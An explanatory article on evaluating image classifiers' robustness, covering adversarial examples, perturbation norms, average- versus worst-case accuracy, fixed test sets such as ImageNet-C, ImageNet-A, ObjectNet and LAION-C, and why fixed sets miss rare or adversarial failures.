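# Worst-case robustness evaluation of image classifiers beyond fixed test sets

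## What it means for an image classifier to be robust

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its robustness is how well its answers stay correct when the image changes in ways that do not affect the right label. Most published scores come from a fixed test set, a collection of labelled images that researchers choose before seeing the model and use unchanged for every model. A search instead starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an altered version that it gets wrong. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when a search may shift each colour value by about 3% of its range.

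### Images, labels and test accuracy

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. In the usual format, each pixel of an 8-bit grey image holds one value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour image holds three, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels therefore has 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Researchers often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so that one step of brightness is 1/255. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every label on its list, then outputs the most probable label.

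Two datasets dominate the literature. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in each of ten classes, which *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists as airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The full ImageNet collection has some 14 million photographs, but in work on classifiers the name usually means the subset used in an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) how they gathered photographs for this subset from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand with 1,000 categories. Each image has one correct label, even if it shows several objects.

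The 2012 version holds 1,431,167 images: about 1.3 million for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers withhold the test labels, so researchers commonly use the validation images as their test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the classifier's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its first five guesses.

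Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. It estimates the chance that the model will correctly classify a new image from the same source. With 10,000 test images, a score of 95% has a sampling margin of only about 0.4 points either way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call test error the best unbiased estimate of a model's error rate on the distribution the test set was drawn from. Clean accuracy gives little information about images from a different source, or about images that nobody photographed but that lie close to a test image.

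### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimisation algorithm to find very small changes to an image's pixel values that made a network return a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they also added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% right. The changes the algorithm found were about a sixteenth as large, but they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

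Szegedy and colleagues suggested that no test set had revealed this because such images may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though they are spread so densely that one lies near virtually every test image. They acknowledged that they did not know how often such images occur.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the changes push the score the same way and it moves by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all equally large, random changes typically move the score by only about εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n.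 This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work on them. Their one-step attack computes how the model's error responds to each pixel value and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1, it produced an error rate of 87.15%. They also showed an ImageNet photograph whose predicted label changed after a change no bigger than the smallest brightness step an 8-bit file can store.

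All this is more than a decade old, and the problem persists despite many proposed defences. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still judged neural networks to be far less robust than human vision.

### How to measure the size of a change

To search near an image, a tester needs a measure of distance. The usual measures are norms, which reduce a list of pixel changes to one number. For example, if four neighbouring values in a grey image change from 100 each to 103, 96, 100 and 100, the differences are 3, −4, 0 and 0.

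- The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed: 2.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.

The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the tester allows under the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10 the most common choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets all 3,072 values change at once, each by up to eight brightness steps. The choice of norm affects which changes count as large. Switching a single colour value from fully off to fully on is about 32 times this ℓ∞ limit, but its ℓ2 size is only 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 1.74 for an eight-step shift in every value.

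Goodfellow and colleagues argued for ℓ∞ on the grounds that an 8-bit file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over a difference that small. That argument doesn't cover changes of up to 8/255, which are instead justified by the judgement that people still recognise the same object. The ℓp norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human viewer but, for most images, a large one in every ℓp norm.

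### Average case and worst case

Write f for the classifier, $x_i$ for the i-th of n test images and $y_i$ for its correct label. The perturbation set $S(x_i)$ contains every changed version of the image that the tester counts as allowed and as leaving the label unchanged, including the original. Average-case accuracy needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution $D(x_i)$ over that set:

$$\text{average-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{x' \sim D(x_i)}\big[f(x') = y_i\big]$$

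Worst-case accuracy needs no distribution. It is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the classifier's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image scores 0 if the classifier fails anywhere in the set.

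Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images, each in four equally likely variants, and gets four of the 40 classifications wrong. Its average-case accuracy is 90%. If the four errors fall on four different images, only six images are classified correctly in every variant, so its worst-case accuracy is 60%. If all four errors fall on the same image, its worst-case accuracy is also 90%. In general, with k equally likely variants per image, the worst-case error rate can be anything from the average error rate up to k times that rate. This bound is useful with four variants, but an ℓ∞ limit allows so many variants that a high average accuracy is compatible with almost any worst-case accuracy.

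In practice, the gap between robustness to worst-case changes and robustness to random noise is large. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, started from the observation that the same classifiers are vulnerable to worst-case changes and fairly robust to random noise. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that random changes five times as large as a successful adversarial one typically caused errors on fewer than 5% of images.

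*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both quantities on the same models. The table compares two versions of ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses the errors that an attack finds during training. An attack is an algorithm that searches a perturbation set for an image the model misclassifies. AutoAttack is a widely used bundle of attacks.

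| Training | Clean accuracy | Average case, random changes up to 0.03 | Average case, random changes up to 0.1 | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 92.6% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 46.34% |

The two middle columns take some arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before any change, and by that measure the adversarially trained network scores higher even at 0.03, with 99.63% against 97.64%. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes "for free". If we instead multiply by clean accuracy, so that images misclassified before any change also count as errors, the ordinary network is nine points ahead under small random changes and falls behind only when the changes get larger.

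The last column reports robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after a stated attack. Because an attack can miss errors that exist, robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Usage varies. Salvatore and colleagues, for instance, use "robust accuracy" for the worst-case quantity itself and treat the attack's result as an upper estimate of it.

### What a worst-case evaluation has to specify

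A worst-case accuracy figure means little unless the perturbation set is specified. A model with 46% robust accuracy at one ε will usually have less at a larger ε, and neither figure measures its accuracy under rotation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) include the perturbation set in what security researchers call a threat model, a description of the adversary's goals, its knowledge and what it may change. They argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one.

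A robustness evaluation also depends on the search method and its budget. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate an average, but random sampling can't reliably find a minimum. At ε = 8/255 each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^3780 different images. A tester can therefore search only part of the set and report which algorithm the search used, how many steps and restarts it ran, and how much information about the model it used. In the ten-image example, a tester who tried only two of the four variants might miss two of the errors and report 80% instead of 60%. Carlini and colleagues also want the search to be adaptive, meaning that its designer knows the particular model and its defence and tries to defeat them.

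The third item is the oracle, which decides the correct label of a changed image. Ideally the oracle is a group of people, but often it is another model. If the oracle rules that one of the four misclassified variants no longer shows the object, that variant no longer counts as an error, and the worst-case figure rises to 70%. When pixel changes are very small, testers normally assume that the label stays the same. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off once changes go beyond that range. A minor change adds little variety to the test, while a major one may leave an image that no longer matches its label.

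### When the worst case matters, and when the average does

The clearest reason to measure worst-case performance is that a classifier may face an opponent. Someone who wants an illicit picture to pass a content filter will keep trying changes until one works, rather than sampling them at random, so the filter's average performance over all the changes they might have tried is irrelevant.

Rare but very harmful errors are a second reason to evaluate the worst case, even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A determined search for failures might distinguish them. If the search finds none, that is some evidence against accidental failures too, though only as good as the search was.

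Gilmer and colleagues share the concern about attackers but doubt that small-norm tests address it. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible and did not find a compelling one. For example, pirates who stream a boxing match past a copyright filter crop the picture or film a television screen, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also submit ordinary images and wait for a mistake, which they call the "test set attack". A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. The adversarially trained network in the table gets 16% of unmodified images wrong, against 5% for the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits do not match real threats well, but argue that a model which fails under such mild changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones,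 so the test can expose weakness even if it cannot establish safety. That seems right, and it is a narrower claim than many defence papers have made.

Average-case performance is a better guide than worst-case performance when inputs are not chosen for their effect on the model. Fog, sensor noise and motion blur do not depend on the classifier's weak points, and test sets of such corruptions rely on this assumption. If no error is unusually harmful either, the error rate matters most. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue in *PRBench* that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. But an average is only as good as the distribution behind it. If a tester samples the wrong kind of noise, the estimate may be precise but won't reflect the conditions the classifier faces.

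Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure between average-case and worst-case robustness. They consider the worst case too conservative because a few rare changes can determine the result, so they count an image as a failure only if the classifier gets more than a chosen fraction of its variants wrong. If that fraction is a quarter, the classifier in the ten-image example scores 100%. This measure suits settings where variation is random and some error is tolerable, but it offers no assurance against an attacker, who will deliberately use the variants that fail.

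In a partial dissent within the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that in security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find and repeat them. In his view, assuming that attackers are always present is as unrealistic as assuming that they never are, so developers should estimate how often they will be. For one defence, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%. If attackers of the assumed kind are present less often than that, the undefended model makes fewer errors overall. For the two networks in the table, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises accuracy under attack by 46, so it breaks even when attackers supply about 19% of the images. A stronger attack than AutoAttack would raise that figure. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the figure falls to a little over 2%.

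## How fixed robustness test sets are built

A fixed test set lets anyone compare a new classifier's score with older classifiers' scores, whereas a search for worst-case images must be repeated for each classifier. For ImageNet classifiers, researchers have built fixed test sets by corrupting existing photographs, collecting new pictures under changed conditions, and keeping only pictures that a reference model misclassifies.

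### Corrupting existing images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

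Each program runs at five severities, from a barely noticeable change to one that nearly destroys the picture. That gives 75 versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in total, and each version keeps the label of its original. Some programs include randomness, so each photograph gets a different fog cloud, but nobody picks the cloud that a given model handles worst. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define corruption robustness as an average-case quantity and contrast it with worst-case robustness.

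Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the model's top-1 error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error, and its mean over the 15 corruptions (mCE), are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

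AlexNet's corruption error is 100% by definition, and lower is better. Suppose a model's error rates at the five severities of fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The model's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%. Fog may still raise the model's error rate as much as it raises AlexNet's. If the model's error rate on clean images is 20% and AlexNet's is 40%, fog adds a total of 150 percentage points to each across the five severities. The relative corruption error, which subtracts each classifier's clean error rate before dividing, is then 100%.

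ResNet-50, a later standard network, had a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE was 76.7%. But its relative mCE was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress between the two was in clean accuracy. The test set can also separate models with similar clean error. ResNeXt-50's clean error was only one point lower than ResNet-50's, yet its mCE was 68.2% and its relative mCE was 88.6%.

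Because the mCE divides by AlexNet's errors, reducing error by one point on a corruption that AlexNet handled well, such as brightness, lowers the mCE more than the same reduction on one it handled badly. Papers also differ in which corruptions they score. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a model before testing, and discouraged training on any of the test corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) instead reports results on all 19, using 100,000 randomly sampled images at each severity, so its figures can't be compared with an mCE from 2019.

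A classifier might cope with simulated fog but not real fog, or the reverse. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested for this kind of mismatch with blur. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracks performance on real blur. The comparison did not cover ImageNet-C's other three corruption groups.

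### Collecting new images under changed conditions

The same paper introduced ImageNet-R (R for renditions), which has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet's original annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. To find renditions, Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed the class. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed pictures that fitted more than one class. The researchers left out classes with few renditions, such as radiators, and avoided near-identical classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which few people can tell apart in cartoons.

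ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of these images, compared with 7.9% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same 200 classes. The gap between the two error rates is a poor summary of robustness, because an adversarially trained network had a smaller gap than ResNet-50 (43.5 percentage points against 56.0) but made more errors on both sets.

ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To build it, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name, restricted the search to black and white, and took 100 results per class. They deleted irrelevant images and those of similar but different classes by hand. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set holds fewer than 50,000 independent drawings. AlexNet classified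 12% of the set correctly. ImageNet-R reuses line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, without the mirrored duplicates, so good scores on both are not independent evidence.

The pictures in both sets come from the web, where people post what they think is worth showing. To control the conditions themselves, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers photograph household objects at home for *ObjectNet*. Randomly drawn instructions gave each worker one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. Almost no class had an example picture, to avoid steering workers towards typical chairs or teapots.

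The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, of which Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 in 313 classes. The most common fault, found in 23% of the images, was photographing a screen instead of a real object. Another 20% came from centres where many workers share the same rooms. Checkers rejected only clear violations, because a stricter rule would have favoured objects that are easy to recognise. With about 160 images per class and 600 combinations of room, angle and rotation, a typical class covers at most about a quarter of the combinations.

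Testers can run an ImageNet classifier directly on only the 113 ObjectNet classes that also exist in ImageNet. These contain 18,574 images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Barbu and colleagues found a 40–45% drop in performance for models published between 2012 and 2018. How much of that drop comes from unusual rotations and rooms is disputed. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objects that Barbu and colleagues ran the models on whole cluttered scenes rather than on just the part showing the labelled object, so a model that names the table under a teapot is marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

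### Keeping only the images a model gets wrong

ImageNet-A goes furthest towards the worst case while still using ordinary, unaltered pictures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of images for 200 ImageNet classes, chiefly from the nature site iNaturalist, from Flickr and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. They then filtered them as follows:

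1. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image, and deleted the image if either network classified any crop correctly.
2. They also deleted it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. They limited each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 images, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the set.
4. They chose clear pictures of a single class by hand from what was left.

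Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 images of dragonflies. Keeping only the images that the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. They then selected 80 by hand, about one in a thousand of the original images. The whole set has 7,500 images. They estimate that their graduate students classified about 90% of it correctly, so people can recognize most of the images.

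This procedure searches a pool of existing pictures once, against one kind of network, so its result depends on that network. The two filtering networks score 0% by construction, and a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scores 2.17%. AlexNet, a far weaker classifier on ordinary photographs, scores 1.77%, so the set hardly distinguishes it from ResNet-50. A version of VGG-19, an older design, scores higher than ResNet-50 at 2.95%, although it makes more errors on clean ImageNet images (25.8% against 23.9%). The most likely explanation is that the filter removed the pictures ResNet-50 tends to classify correctly and left some that VGG-19 tends to classify correctly.

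Models other than ResNet-50 also misclassify most of these images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores 2.16%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches), scores only 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that many networks share weaknesses, which seems right. But ImageNet-A accuracy does not estimate how often a model fails on any natural stream of photographs. Nor does it rank models neutrally, because the choice of images depends on the model used to filter them. If they had filtered with DeiT-base, the 28.2% of images it classifies correctly would have been removed and other images would have been kept.

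### LAION-C, a set for models trained on the web

Scores on all these sets have risen a great deal. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from unlabelled images, and tests it by training a simple classifier on top with ImageNet's training set. The model beats its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, and has the best result on ImageNet-C among the models compared. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet it comes close behind PE. PE and SigLIP 2, both trained with weaker supervision than hand-made labels, now do better on these two sets than ViT-22B, the strongest model trained on labelled images.

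Gains on ImageNet-C are hard to interpret. When Hendrycks and Dietterich published it, most classifiers were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, so fog and heavy noise were new to them. Many current models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common. A higher score could mean that a model handles unfamiliar corruptions better, or that its training data included similar ones.

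Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built a replacement for ImageNet-C with this in mind. Its name comes from LAION, a family of public collections of web images with captions that developers use for training. They looked for distortions so artificial that they would hardly occur even there, and settled on six:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
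- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short line segments, each in the average colour of its area.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

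Each distortion has five intensities and is applied to ImageNet validation photographs. Li and colleagues grouped these photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and tool, so that people could do the same task as the models. They drew 500 candidates per class and removed by hand any that showed objects from two classes or needed particular cultural knowledge. That left 273 per class, enough for a difference of 3% between two models to be statistically significant. With 16 classes, six distortions and five intensities, the set has 131,040 images, of which random guessing would get 6.25% right.

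For LAION-C, Li and colleagues dropped simpler distortions that current models handled easily, and set the intensities so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would fall to chance at the highest intensity. LAION-C therefore also depends on the models of its time, but less than ImageNet-A does, because Li and colleagues selected types of distortion rather than individual images.

### Whether web-trained models already know the corruptions

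Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar to web-trained models and that LAION-C is less so. For one of these, they searched the LAION data for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures that resemble them. This is good evidence that the training data contains such images, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much a model gains from them.

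Li and colleagues also compared difficulty by running the same models on LAION-C and on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off, while those on LAION-C stayed low and spread out. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new, because a test can also be hard when it destroys information, and the stickers hide about 92% of the object at the highest intensity. Li and colleagues also picked the distortions partly because models found them hard, so their difficulty isn't independent evidence that they are new. They acknowledge, too, that a model with near-perfect scores on a set may simply generalise well.

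The most informative of the three is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares two collections of images by passing both through a neural network and measuring how far apart the means and spreads of the resulting features are. Using a network trained on web images, Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The difference is large and doesn't depend on any classifier's score. But the FID is affected by everything in the images, including which objects they show, so even the undistorted photographs would be some distance from a general sample of web images. It also compares whole collections, so a large distance doesn't rule out a small share of foggy images in LAION, which may be enough for a model to learn fog from.

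The evidence makes exposure close to certain, but it does not show how much of the rise in ImageNet-C scores is due to exposure. Measuring that would require removing the corrupted images from a training collection, training again and comparing the results. There are hints from other work that familiarity matters. Li and colleagues report that Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that some training methods meant to improve robustness in general worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. The 2020 ImageNet-R paper had already noted that training on Instagram pictures could help on its test set, but that Instagram contains many renditions.

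LAION-C seems more useful than ImageNet-C for comparing current models. Among nine models trained on LAION data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common sets. Across 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two sets (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so roughly one pair of models in six changes order from one set to the other.

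### People against models

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 students. The students worked in a darkened laboratory, where they looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on distortions different from those in the test. Each student judged 600 images, for a total of 11,400 judgments. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" is the best of the 18 models for which Li and colleagues list separate scores. The last two columns show the accuracy of ViT-H, a large vision transformer, before and after extra training on the distortions.

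| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
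| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

On the last three distortions, the best model beats the best person by 18 to 41 points. The differences on the first three are all smaller than the sampling margin of five or six points either way. The margin is that wide because each person saw only two distortions, so about six people judged each one, and each person's score on a distortion is based on 300 images. People did beat every model on Vertical Lines at the highest intensity.

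The strongest model, a version of EVA, averages 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. Most models score lower. A ResNet-50 gets 19.9%, and the general-purpose chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and since replaced, got 54.1% and 50.2%.

Li and colleagues see a "paradigm shift" from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people. The results support this for the distortions and time limits tested, but they don't show that models recognise hidden objects better than people do. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the remaining background. For example, blue water at the edges of a picture makes "boat" or "fish" a good guess even if stickers cover the object. People and models also fail on different images. Their agreement reached only about 0.45 on a scale where 0 means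 no more overlap in errors than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

The last two columns of the table come from a check that the test can be solved. Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. Accuracy on Mosaic rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, and at its highest intensity from 14.7% to 47.7%, while accuracy on undistorted images barely changed. So most of the distorted images still contain enough information to be identified. The results for Geometric Shapes and Stickers are less certain, because the scores Li and colleagues list by intensity do not average to their overall scores.

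The check does not show that a model could reach 80.6% without training on mosaics, or that the information it learned to use is about the object. Another model scores 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard without such training, while ViT-H scores 97.8% with it, so the new scores are not the ceiling that Li and colleagues take them to be.

It does show how much exposure can raise scores, which none of the three comparisons with the LAION data could. The exposure was far more concentrated than anything on the web, but the 35-point difference on Mosaic is larger than the gap between the best model and ViT-B/32, a much smaller transformer. For this reason, Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C. A high score from a model trained on it would no longer be evidence of how that model handles new distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already cited experiments in which training a network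 on one type of blur was not enough to make it handle the others.

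## Why a fixed test set misses the worst inputs

A fixed test set can miss a classifier's worst inputs for three reasons. It is a finite sample, so it may not contain a rare failure. Its makers normally choose the images without looking at the model under test, so few of them trigger that model's particular errors. And researchers use the same set for years, so they may come to favour methods that happen to suit it. The first two reasons are well established. The evidence on reuse is mixed and depends on whether researchers reuse a set of photographs or a list of corruptions.

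### What a sample without failures proves

Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of the images from some source, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier has no failures on n test images, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for trials that recorded no harm, and warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless.

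For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the bound is 0.006%. A service that classified a million such images a day could still make 60 errors daily. Every ImageNet classifier makes far more errors than that, so the rule is more useful when applied to one kind of failure at a time, which leaves a smaller sample. For example, the validation set has only 50 ambulances, so a classifier that gets all of them right could still fail on about 6% of ambulances.

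The rule also requires independent draws. ImageNet-C's 3.75 million files come from only 50,000 photographs, so dividing 3 by 3.75 million would greatly overstate what a test with no errors proves.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, which can be narrower than it looks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one network on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the published files, which have the same kind of noise plus JPEG compression. People find the two versions hard to tell apart.

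The bound gives little information about worst-case accuracy because, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, the source may almost never produce an adversarial example even if one lies near virtually every test image.

### Random draws against an optimiser

A tester can instead sample variants of each test image. Suppose one in a million variants of an image fools the model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include at least one of them is

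$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If a model misclassifies one in a million variants of an image, a tester would need about three million random draws to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If all 10,000 images in a test set were like this one, the model's worst-case accuracy would be 0%. But 1,000 draws per image would expose errors on only about ten images, so the tester would report an accuracy of 99.9%.

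An optimiser can find errors far more effectively because it uses the model's scores as well as its predicted labels. If the model still classifies a variant correctly but the score of a wrong label has risen, a further change in the same direction may produce an error. The gradient measures how the scores respond to each pixel value, and it gives the most effective direction for a small change.

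The size of this advantage is easiest to calculate for a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of d pixel values. Its errors then fill one side of a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The distance r from the clean image to the nearest error is therefore

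$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The number of pixels does not affect r, but the typical length of the noise is σ√d. Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is 0.23 away, while noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as far.

Even if only one noisy copy in a million is misclassified, the nearest error is just 0.48 away. The gradient points towards that error, so an optimiser can reach it in one step. Random search needs about a million draws to find an error, and the change it finds is about twelve times as long. If the tester shrinks the noise until its typical length is also 0.48, only about one draw in 10^669 crosses the decision boundary.

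This is the same √d advantage as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves it for uniform noise, and Fawzi extended it to searches that optimise within m randomly chosen directions, where the factor is about √(d/m). For a CIFAR-10 image and 250 directions, the factor is 3.5, compared with 55 for pure noise, so an optimiser keeps most of its advantage even when restricted to a small part of the space.

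Gradient-based search depends on the classifier's scores sloping towards an error. If the scores are flat around the image, or slope away from the nearest error, the gradient doesn't help the optimiser find that error, and the search may do no better than random draws.

### Whether errors under attack differ from errors under noise

The same geometry explains why images chosen without using the model rarely expose its errors. A random change to an image has only a very small component in the direction to which a particular model is most sensitive. That direction differs somewhat between models, so one fixed set of changes can't be the worst case for two different models. ImageNet-A shows that models share some weaknesses, but its images were found by running a model.

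Ford and colleagues nevertheless argue that attacks and random noise find the same kind of error. In their view, a model's errors form large regions. Noise sometimes lands in these regions, and an attack finds their nearest edge. To test this, they measured the noise level at which the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of each test image, and the distance from the image to the nearest error that a gradient attack could find. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images came close to the formula that relates these two measurements when the edge of the error region is flat. An adversarially trained network departed from the formula most, with errors farther away than predicted.

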